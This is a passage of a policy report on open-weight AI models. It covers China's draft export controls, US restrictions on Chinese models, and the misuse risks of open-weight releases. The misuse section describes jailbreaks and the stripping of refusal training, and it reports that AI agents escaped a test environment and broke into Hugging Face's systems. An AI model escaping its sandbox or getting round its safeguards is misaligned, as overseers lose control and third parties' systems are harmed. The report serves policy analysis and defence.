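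The top-ten test is much vaguer. A model could qualify through its overall performance, a specialised skill, global usage, safety, training efficiency or other measures, and the ministries have not said whose rankings count. A small model that led a narrow benchmark could need a licence. A new model has no usage until people can access it, so the usage measure would matter more for a company like Moonshot, which sells access to a model for a week or two before publishing the weights.

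The draft would also cover some models because of their training data. The ministries would prohibit exports of models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class in its data laws, and require licences for exports of models trained on "important data". The cyberspace regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. These entries would apply even if the data never leaves China, because they cover what the developer made from it.

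The draft has two exceptions for important data. One covers data that anyone can lawfully obtain. The other applies when important data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of the data used, and the developer must also show that:

- the data did not substantially improve core research and development in its field
- the developer took the necessary security measures
- the model does not reproduce the data in its answers

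If the ministry counts by tokens, a training set of 30 trillion tokens could include up to 30 billion tokens of important data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that a model within these exceptions may still need a licence because of its size or ranking. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times, can be read to mean that the size test applies only to models trained on important data. But *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the American law firm Akin, also lists the data and size tests separately. Separate tests would cover many more models.

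Other entries deal with what a model can do. The ministries would prohibit exports of certain technology for generating malicious code and restrict tools that find software vulnerabilities. They would also restrict some AI agent technology, such as task planning and tool use, that exceeds specified performance levels. A developer would have to check these entries even if its model had fewer than 2 trillion parameters.

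### One model by four routes

Suppose a Chinese developer has a model with 2.5 trillion parameters, trained without any core or important data, and has not published the weights. A bank in another country wants to use it. The Ministry of Commerce explained in a question-and-answer statement, which IT之家 reprinted, that the main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The answer depends on how the bank gets access:

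| Route | What leaves China | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| The bank uses an API served from China | The model's answers | No licence needed |
| The developer installs the weights on the bank's servers | The weights, to a foreign customer | Licence needed |
| The developer runs the model in its own data centre abroad | The weights, under the developer's control | Licence needed, but can be automatic |
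| The developer publishes the weights | The weights, to anyone | Licence needed, but can be automatic |

On the second route, the developer still needs a licence even if it keeps the intellectual property, because the bank receives the ability to run the model. On the third route, the developer keeps control of the weights but moves them out of China. A company might do this to give foreign customers faster service or to meet local rules.

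Publishing a model's weights makes the second route easier, because published weights fall outside the controls. The developer can then install the same files on the bank's servers without a licence. The draft therefore puts the heaviest burden on private sales of unpublished weights.

That burden matters for governments that want their own copy of a Chinese model whose weights are not public. The ministry could license an installation in one country and refuse it in another. It has already promised to give more help with technology exports for training and shared projects between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. It cannot choose between countries in this way with an open release, because anyone can download the model. Using a model through an API needs no licence, but it leaves the bank dependent on its supplier.

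The ministry also excludes "lightweight" models that run on a customer's device. This should help companies that put a small Chinese model on a phone or laptop, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that the ministry has not fully defined "lightweight". An insurer that runs Qwen3.8-27B on its own graphics card should be much less exposed to the controls than one that needs the next Kimi model.

### Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4

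Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which puts it above the size threshold. But Moonshot published the weights in July, so they are in the public domain and the draft would not restrict them. The same should apply to the methods in the 47-page technical report that Moonshot released with the weights, described in The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. Moonshot would still need a licence to export unpublished core technology, such as important checkpoints or private training methods.

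DeepSeek V4 is below the first two thresholds. ChinaTalk found no DeepSeek model with more than 2 trillion parameters and no released Chinese model trained with 10²⁶ operations. V4 could still qualify through a top-ten ranking, most plausibly for usage, because DeepSeek handles a large share of OpenRouter's traffic. Since V4's weights are already public, whether DeepSeek's models qualify matters mainly for its next one.

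Kimi K3.1 Pro is a more useful test of current policy. Moonshot launched it on 23 October, a week after the announcement, and published the weights on 4 November. Its 2.8 trillion parameters meet the size condition, and its weights were not yet public when the registration duty began, so Moonshot probably had to register the release. It may have done so without announcing it.

The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that Moonshot had removed cyber-related material from K3.1 Pro's training data so that the open weights would not advance the frontier of hacking ability. The removal was also a sensible precaution under the draft's cyber entries. Moonshot must have started removing the material before 16 October, because developers choose training data long before launch. It could have known about the planned controls, since the ministries had consulted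 leading AI companies before publishing the draft.

### What an automatic licence leaves in the state's hands

The ministry says automatic licensing will let developers of open-source AI export "upon registration", as Global Times puts it. If it works as promised, a developer will submit a form and then publish. But Akin notes the ministry has not released all the details, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies not to treat the planned exceptions as current law.

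The National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that companies would still need approval under the draft's biomedical entries, even when that approval is automatic. An automatic licence for model weights would likewise require developers to wait for the ministry's approval before publishing, whereas without a licence requirement they could publish unless an official intervened. The ministry could stop a release by leaving the application unanswered, or end automatic treatment for models above a certain capability.

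The exemption for public technology does not protect a new model from export licensing, because the model is not public until its developer publishes it. Each flagship model would therefore need a license once, before its release. Refusing the license would prevent the release, but only if the refusal came before publication.

Webster writes that the Chinese government could already stop companies from releasing weights by legal or other means. The draft catalogue would add a routine procedure in which officials would hear about a release in advance and could refuse it on published grounds, without having to pressure a company informally or open an investigation.

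### The first registrations

A duty to register took effect on 16 October, and DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October. Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that both had also finished the procedures for open release and overseas licensing. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) calls this an approval, although the new duty was to register.

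Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reports that MiniMax confirmed it had registered some recent and upcoming models. This suggests that companies can register a model before release, and that the ministry treats open releases as exports. But the state-media account did not identify the models or the destination countries, as Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) notes. The registrations therefore show that the process can be quick, but not how the ministry would treat a model it considered dangerous.

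On 20 November, five days after the comment period closed, Akin said that the registration duty was in force but that the list of technologies and the activities that companies must register were still unsettled. The promised automatic licences were still at the proposal stage.

### A coming cut-off or limited oversight

Those who expect a cut-off can point to the history of the catalogue. In recent years Beijing has mostly used it for technologies that other countries depend on, such as the processing of rare earths and battery materials. In 2020 Beijing added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？*, a Hong Kong commentary that supports the new controls, describes AI as leverage against American chip restrictions. Thorbecke takes a middle position in *No, China isn’t killing its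 open AI (yet)*, arguing that Beijing is not stopping the flow of models now but is making clear that it can.

Alternatively, China may want to supervise a few sensitive transfers while most AI exports continue. The ministry calls the controls precise and limited. Lawyers quoted in etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) said the ministries had changed an earlier draft to reflect companies' concerns. Yuyuantantian wrote that the catalogue was meant to "define boundaries rather than simply restrict the export of AI technology". These accounts are official or officially selected, so they are better evidence of what Beijing wants companies and foreign users to believe than of what it will do.

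Events since October support the milder view. Moonshot published one of the largest open models in the world less than three weeks after the announcement. *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), an article in People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, then praised the release and celebrated 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. It also presented open models as a cheap way for developing countries to get frontier capabilities. A government preparing to stop releases within weeks would be unlikely to promote them like this.

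Withholding weights would also put less pressure on importers than withholding rare earths. A factory uses up its supply and has to buy more, but importers would keep the models they had already downloaded, so the pressure would build slowly. It would end once a developer elsewhere published a better model. American open models were about three months behind Chinese ones in early December, so Beijing would risk losing market share for a fairly brief advantage.

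The risk is greater for individual models. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes Chinese AI policy since 2017 as alternating between growth and control, depending partly on how strong the leadership believes China's technology is. If that pattern continues, Beijing will become more cautious as Chinese models approach or pass the best American ones. It might then hold back one model with exceptional cyber skills and let companies publish the rest. Importers would still get new Chinese weights, but without the capabilities that governments most need for their own defence.

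Importers need to plan for this uncertainty before the rules are final. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, warns that Indian companies using DeepSeek or Qwen may face uncertainty about future releases and how they can deploy them. Chinese developers have a reason to publish large models early, since anything public before the catalogue takes effect will be exempt. A burst of releases this winter would therefore be weak evidence of Beijing's long-term policy. Beijing's decision on the first flagship model that needs a licence under the final catalogue will be better evidence.

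## American support for open models and limits on Chinese ones

American law can hurt a firm that builds on Chinese models even if Beijing never blocks a release. The US government wants allies to build on American open models, and has pursued this mainly with encouragement and a little research money. It also wants to keep Chinese models out of sensitive American systems. It already has a law on defence contracts for this purpose, and Congress is considering much broader limits.

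### Public support since the AI Action Plan

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, says open models are valuable because start-ups can use them without depending on one supplier, and because many businesses and governments have data too sensitive to send to a closed developer. The White House also expects open models to become the standard in parts of business and research worldwide, and wants America to have leading ones. The plan leaves each developer to decide whether to publish its weights.

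The plan's practical measures are modest, and none of them pays a company to train an open model near the frontier. The plan calls for a better market in computing time, so that start-ups and universities can rent large amounts without long contracts. It also calls for giving researchers more computing, data and models, and for helping small businesses that want to adopt open models.

One of the largest grants since then came in August 2025, when the National Science Foundation committed $75 million to the research institute Ai2 for open science models. Nvidia added $77 million. Those sums are far too small to train a frontier model. The strongest American open models of 2026, such as Amazon's Ergo and Meta's Muse Spark Open, came from companies that had commercial reasons to release them. In September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of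 Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

The White House also ordered the Commerce Department in July 2025 to set up an AI export programme. Groups of companies propose packages for foreign buyers that combine chips, data systems, models, security and applications, and the government helps to finance and promote the ones it selects. The order doesn't specify whether the models must be open or closed, so a package can include an open one. But companies have little reason to offer a free model unless they earn enough from the rest of the package. Leicht, who co-wrote a report on how such a programme could work, advises importing countries to seek government-backed agreements with the major developers, which keep their best models closed.

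### The Pentagon's ban and the Senate's proposal

The main restriction in force is the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* (listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws), which Congress passed in December 2025. It requires the Pentagon to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, the hedge fund High Flyer, from its systems, and bars contractors from using it on Pentagon contracts. The defence secretary must also consider excluding AI from other companies that pose a security risk, if they are based in China or another adversary country, controlled from one, or on certain US blacklists. The secretary can grant waivers case by case, such as for research, testing or mission-critical work. A Homeland Security order already excludes DeepSeek from civilian agencies, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

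Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would widen the Pentagon's ban considerably. The text in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) makes these changes:

- It names ten more developers: Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance, Xiaomi and 01.AI.
- It adds any "derivative model" of AI from the named companies.
- It requires the secretary to issue guidance on other risky companies' AI, where the current law only requires the secretary to consider it. Contractors would have to comply 90 days later.

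A derivative model is one whose weights, parameters or training outputs come "in whole or in material part" from another model. This includes models made by fine-tuning, quantisation, distillation or merging (combining the weights of several models).

The Senate Armed Services Committee sent the bill to the full Senate on 15 June 2026. By mid-October the House had passed its own version but the Senate had not (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers still had to agree on one text, and negotiators could change or drop Section 1651. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades, usually in December, so it should be clear soon whether Section 1651 will become law.

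### From Qwen to a defence contractor

Suppose a German firm fine-tunes Qwen to read aircraft maintenance records and builds a product around it. An American company that repairs both civilian and military aircraft wants to buy the product.

| Step | Law now | With Section 1651 |
|---|---|---|
| The firm downloads and fine-tunes Qwen | Legal | Legal, but the result is a derivative model |
| It sells the product to a European airline | Legal | Legal |
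| The American company uses it on civilian aircraft | Legal | Legal |
| The American company uses it on a Pentagon contract | Legal unless the defence secretary excludes it | Illegal without a waiver |

Section 1651 would forbid the contractor to use the product on Pentagon work, but it would not forbid the sale. A contractor with no other use for the product would not buy it. One with civilian work might also refuse, because it would have to keep the product strictly away from its military contracts. The ban would apparently apply as soon as the bill became law, since the 30-day deadline in the existing section has long passed.

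The definition depends on where the weights came from, so the firm's model would still be a derivative of Qwen if the firm renamed it, compressed it, merged it with another or built it from somebody else's fine-tune of Qwen. Section 1652 would also require a contractor to submit an inventory of each model's supplier, origin and lineage before winning or renewing a Pentagon contract for anything that uses AI. The contractor would also have to be able to supply an updated inventory within 48 hours. The repair company would therefore have to ask the German firm what its model is built on. The firm could lie, or might not know if it had bought a model that others had already adapted several times, and the contractor would then be giving the Pentagon false information.

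The firm could instead keep the Qwen product for European customers and build a second version on Mistral's weights for American ones. It would have to fine-tune and test twice, and some risk would remain because Section 1651 makes any company that provides a derivative of a Chinese model a "covered artificial intelligence company". The secretary could then exclude the firm's other AI, including the Mistral version, after finding that it posed a security risk.

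The clause could also apply to American models. Cursor's Composer 2, which is based on Kimi, looks like a clear case. Inkling's status would depend on whether its early training data from Kimi counts as a "material part", a term the section does not define. A firm that chooses an American open model to stay eligible for Pentagon work would still have to check how the developer trained it.

### Proposals for wider limits

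Lawmakers were already considering broader curbs when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. About a year earlier, House members had proposed the No Adversarial AI Act, which MeriTalk reported would stop agencies from buying or using models from companies tied to foreign adversaries unless they get special approval. Five days after the K3 launch, a senator introduced a bill to bar certain AI models from the whole federal government, according to AIP's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026* (2026). The timing alone does not show that K3 prompted the bill.

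The broadest proposal, which predates all of these, is Senator Josh Hawley's *Decoupling Americas Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* (2025). It would prohibit imports of AI technology developed in China, starting 180 days after it became law. Its literal wording could make it illegal for an American to download Qwen from a foreign server. Each of these bills, and the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) in the House, will lapse unless Congress passes it by 3 January 2027, when a new Congress begins.

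A joint investigation by two House committees ended on 20 November with recommendations to restrict Chinese models, but not to ban them generally. Yeni Safak reports that the committees' chairmen want to prohibit Chinese models in government systems and all federal contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want to bar organisations from buying Chinese models with federal cybersecurity grants.

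The government could also put more Chinese developers on the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist. In April 2026 the House's China committee wanted the department to consider adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill from the same month, would have the government identify companies that improperly copy American models and consider them for the list or for sanctions under emergency powers. By mid-October the government had listed no company over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

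The Entity List restricts what others may supply to a company but does not forbid anyone to use its products. Z.ai was already on the list when it published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and people around the world can download both. Adding Moonshot would therefore affect importers little at first. It would hurt Moonshot's later models by making American chips even harder for it to obtain than under the November 2026 rule on rented chips. Emergency sanctions could do more immediate damage if they forbade Americans to deal with Moonshot at all, since American hosting companies sell access to Kimi K3 and some share the revenue with Moonshot.

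### Security and cost

In its report on the investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment. Another House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The Homeland Security Committee expects AI models to be harder to remove, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Replacing them could take months.

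This is a good argument for acting early in defence and infrastructure, where replacement would be slowest. The comparison with Huawei is otherwise weaker, because Huawei could send updates to equipment it had already sold, while a developer has no access to a copy of its model on someone else's server. The remaining danger is whatever the developer trained into the weights. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that the State Department says Chinese models promote Beijing's narratives and censor dissent, and that China's embassy in London called this baseless.

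The House report also raises the risk of cyberattacks. It cites an American developer's finding in September that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which five months earlier had been considered too dangerous for general release. The report adds that anyone can remove the Z.ai model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. But a rule about what contractors may use would not stop an attacker from downloading the model, so this evidence is more relevant to whether developers should publish such weights at all.

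Critics of a general ban have doubts about its legality and economic cost. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CNBC that a ban on freely available models could conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security thought the administration might worry about harming start-ups that rely on Chinese models. Both preferred setting procurement rules and publishing findings about security risks.

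The House investigation itself found that companies adopt Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and close to the frontier, and that no American open model competes at the price and performance customers want. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash has approved several Chinese model families. In early December, a company forced to switch from the best Chinese open model to the best American one would have fallen back almost three months in capability. A ban might help American developers by giving them customers who had no cheaper choice. Leicht warns middle powers against protecting weak national models this way, because their own businesses then have to compete using worse tools, and the same would apply to American businesses.

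Procurement limits are easier to defend than a general ban because the government can choose what it buys without restricting what everyone else downloads, and it pays for the extra security itself. But the derivative-model clause also gives suppliers a reason to avoid Chinese weights in products they don't sell to the Pentagon.

### What an importer could lose while China keeps publishing

An insurer that runs Qwen on its own server and has no American customers would lose nothing under Section 1651. A software company that sells a product built on Qwen to American firms could lose every customer that needs the product for defence work. If Congress adopted the House recommendations, the company could also lose sales for other federal contracts and for sensitive uses in critical infrastructure. It would then have to rebuild its product on another model or give up those sales.

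If Congress banned Chinese models generally, Hugging Face and American hosting companies might have to stop offering them, even to users abroad. Importers could turn to ModelScope or to hosts outside the United States, but they would have fewer options and might pay more.

Chips give the US government influence over importers that never sell anything to Americans. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots and factories, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips and so remains exposed to American jurisdiction. Brookings expects Washington might threaten to attach licence conditions to advanced chips or tighten the terms of cloud contracts if middle powers tried to build their own AI capacity together. Washington could also use these powers against Chinese models, by making countries that depend on American chips choose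 between those chips and Chinese weights.

Washington may also ask countries to choose between alliances. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led AI supply-chain agreement with 24 signatories. The letter would tell 35 governments that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. Its immediate target was China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Kazakhstan has joined both groups. Reuters, which reported the letter in August, could not determine whether the State Department would send it.

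An importer that gives up Chinese weights to keep American customers could switch to a closed American model, but American law can cut off access to that too. In June 2026, an export control barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order. An importer using an American open model would keep its copy, and could still sell to defence contractors as long as the model was not derived from a Chinese one. Based on the lags in early December, the American open model would be about six months behind the best closed one.

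## Misuse of open models and the pressure it puts on release

Criminals and hostile governments can download published weights as easily as an insurer or a ministry can. Fear of misuse gives developers and governments a reason to withhold weights, whichever country a model comes from. That reason gets stronger as open models improve, so it applies most to the capable new releases that importers are waiting for.

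### What a developer gives up by publishing

A company that runs a closed model can filter suspicious requests, block an account, fix a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a company permanently loses this control when it publishes the weights, because anyone can copy them, pass them on and run them on a private machine. A hosting company can still monitor its own customers, but an attacker can choose a less careful host or buy hardware.

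The main safeguard that stays with the weights is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Someone who can alter the model can usually undo it. When Anthropic tested this on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with two sets of harmful requests, the original model refused more than 90 percent and an altered copy refused only 2 or 3 percent (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The copy kept roughly the same general scientific ability. Other people published altered versions within days of the model's launch. Thousands of models with their safeguards removed are available on Hugging Face, according to the *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank.

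Users can also remove safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training through ordinary fine-tuning, and standard tests often missed the change. An insurer that fine-tunes a model on old claims could end up with a public chatbot that answers requests the original model would have refused.

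A developer can prohibit misuse in its licence but has little chance of enforcing the ban. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but its models were allegedly used in Chinese military work.

### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

Losing control of a model matters only if the model can do something dangerous. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers what the model can do and what it refuses to do. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, as an attacker might, so the results don't reflect any filters on Z.ai's hosted service.

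One of the two main tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It scores points for 16 achievements, from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. The other test, CTF-Archive, consists of difficult hacking puzzles.

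| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI tested the American models with their external filters switched off. Ordinary customers can't switch them off, so for a would-be attacker, GLM-5.2's disadvantage may be smaller than the gap in these scores.

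GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how CAISI framed the request. CAISI sent 30 openly malicious requests, and the model refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards). But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building attacks but state no malicious purpose. The non-profit SaferAI got a similar result, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test.

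In CAISI's biology test, GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test measures how readily the model answers questions about dangerous biology but not whether it could help anyone make a weapon.

CAISI did not test a copy of the model with its refusals removed, so it treats its results as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse it. The capability scores, however, can overstate how useful the model would be in a real attack. ExploitBench supplies a known flaw and a program to attack, while a criminal also has to find victims who run the flawed version, reach them and avoid detection. A security consultant quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had seen hackers on Russian-language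 forums discuss how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak, which is evidence of interest but not of successful attacks.

### Firefox fixes turned into attacks

In October 2026, Epoch AI ran a test that was closer to a real attack, using GLM-5.3 on a version of Firefox that people were using at the time. Mozilla publishes the code of its security fixes before it ships them to users. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements, but anyone who works out what a fix repairs can attack people who still have the old version. Security researchers call the time between publishing a fix and shipping it the patch gap.

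In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 a Firefox version, a few simple tools and only the information that was public when that version came out. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users. The model then had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. It chose the flaws and planned the attack without further help. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and the computing cost about $1,000 per version. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

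Memorised answers are unlikely to explain these results, because Z.ai published GLM-5.3 before any of the six versions came out. Memorisation is a bigger problem in tests on older code. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on finding flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. Code memorised in training contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

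The six successes are less independent than they look, because all the attacks on the most recent versions also needed one separate, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's other protections. Epoch reported that flaw and Mozilla fixed it in the 27 October update, which should make similar attacks harder. Epoch also spent around $100,000 trying to attack Chrome in the same way, and every attempt failed.

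The $1,000 figure leaves out preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, and the six successful attacks account for only about $6,000 of that. Part of the rest paid for a realistic offline environment. A criminal would not need one but would still have to pay for some failed experiments.

Epoch did not attack any real users, so its study cannot show how many people would visit such a page or how quickly Mozilla would notice. Ament and colleagues also do not say whether open models will help attackers more than defenders.

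### How much an open model adds

Epoch bought access to GLM-5.3 by the token, and no provider, including Z.ai, blocked the work. An attacker could therefore have done the same without downloading the weights. Defenders of open releases argue more broadly that the danger of a release is only what it adds to the hacking tools and closed models criminals already have, known as its marginal risk. If that risk is small, they argue, withholding the weights hurts honest users a lot and protects few people.

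There is good evidence for this view. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, both closed models. Open models were also well behind until recently. In July CAISI (2026) published a joint test with AISI of Moonshot's Kimi K3, shortly before the weights came out. Kimi K3 did not get as far as running its own code in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the most capable closed models did so in 20 on average. It completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no defenders in one of ten runs, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites the ExploitBench result as a sign that the alarm may exceed the threat.

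GLM-5.3 weakened that argument within about a month. In Anthropic's ExploitBench runs, it built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI separately judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open model so far and put it about four months behind the American frontier. Irregular's tests suggest a larger gap. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

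Critics of open releases also object to comparing open models with closed ones whose safeguards are turned off. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, depending on the technique, but the same techniques failed against Claude. When someone finds a jailbreak for a closed model, the developer can fix it for every user at once.

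Open models probably give the most help to attackers who lack skill or time. In one Anthropic experiment, a researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. The model combined them into a working attack in eight hours. The work cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of the researcher's attention. An expert could have done this without AI, but most criminals are not experts in attacking browsers.

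A release's marginal risk also depends on what the new model is compared with. Each release can look like a modest step when compared with the previous open model. In Z.ai's own ExploitBench results, GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, Kimi K3 32 percent and GLM-5.3 54 percent. Those three models came out within about ten weeks and more than doubled the best open score. Marginal risk is a sensible way to judge one release, but someone also has to track the total risk added across releases.

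By this reasoning, the first developer to release a model with a new dangerous capability faces most of the pressure. Once GLM-5.3's weights were public, another open model with the same skills would have added little risk. Importers can therefore expect developers to find it easier to justify releasing models that match existing open ones than models that exceed them.

### The case for defenders

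In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. One incident does not settle the argument, since nobody knows how well Hugging Face would have managed with another model.

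Open weights have practical advantages in an emergency. The victim of a cyberattack can keep the details of the break-in on its own machines. It also avoids the refusals a closed model may give when asked to analyse an attack, since defensive and criminal requests often look alike. OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before they can use the models best at building attacks. A hospital in a middle power may not qualify, or may qualify too late. For importers, that is probably the best security argument for open releases.

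The lag between closed and open models also gives defenders time to fix software before a comparable open model is released. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai published a model with comparable skills four to five months later. Mozilla, which had early access to Mythos, fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox that April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Importers without access to Mythos also benefit when they install the repaired software.

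Even so, Firefox was the browser that GLM-5.3 broke into that autumn. The head start let Mozilla remove many flaws, but it did not find all of them, and each published fix gave attackers a new hint. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, so a fix that Mozilla publishes just after one update could wait almost seven days for the next, about 14 times as long as GLM-5.3's fastest attack took. Human-led attackers are also quick. In *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), a researcher at the security firm Dream told Axios that one attacker had built a working exploit nine hours after the disclosure of a critical flaw. Experts in the same article expected that, over the next two to three years, attackers would start to automate their work before defenders saw gains from AI. Defenders can narrow the gap by keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, as Epoch recommends,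 but this is harder for open-source projects that work in public.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Worries about misuse have already delayed at least one release of Chinese weights. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). Paying customers could use the model immediately, while selected security partners tested it. The weights came out in late August.

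Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's skill at exploiting them then grew more than the company intended. Other developers may also not know how dangerous a model is until they have finished it, when they have spent most of the money and customers are waiting.

The delay does not seem to have made the safeguards strong, since Anthropic got past them easily in September. Z.ai also published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, the version Anthropic used for its $20.40 attack, while it was still holding back the full model. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the delay was for safety or for sales, because Z.ai was the only seller of GLM-5.3 during that time. Two weeks is a trivial wait for an importer, and the delay matters more as a precedent, since a company that has called its model too risky to publish at launch will find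 it harder to publish a stronger one without any tests.

### Limits that developers set for themselves

Developers decide largely for themselves when a model is too dangerous to publish. In 2025 Özcan and colleagues found no common industry standard. Some companies had detailed safety frameworks, but Mistral had published only a framework for moderating what users type in, and Meta had released its most advanced open models without publishing an assessment against its own framework. OpenAI postponed its open model that year to run extra safety tests under its own rules and without outside oversight. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

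Attackers can download whatever the least cautious capable developer releases. A company that holds back a dangerous model may lose customers and protect nobody if a competitor publishes a similar one a month later. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed frontier models, but it reportedly does not cover open ones. Chinese officials could still block a release over misuse, as the draft export catalogue allows.

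Developers can also reduce the dangerous knowledge in a model before releasing it, as Moonshot tried to do by removing cyber-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. Researchers are working on ways to remove selected skills from a finished model and to keep safeguards working after further training. The Centre for Future Generations considers both approaches promising but untested against determined attackers. If they work, importers will keep getting new open-weight models, but those models will lack some of the skills the importers' own security teams would want.

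### European rules for open models

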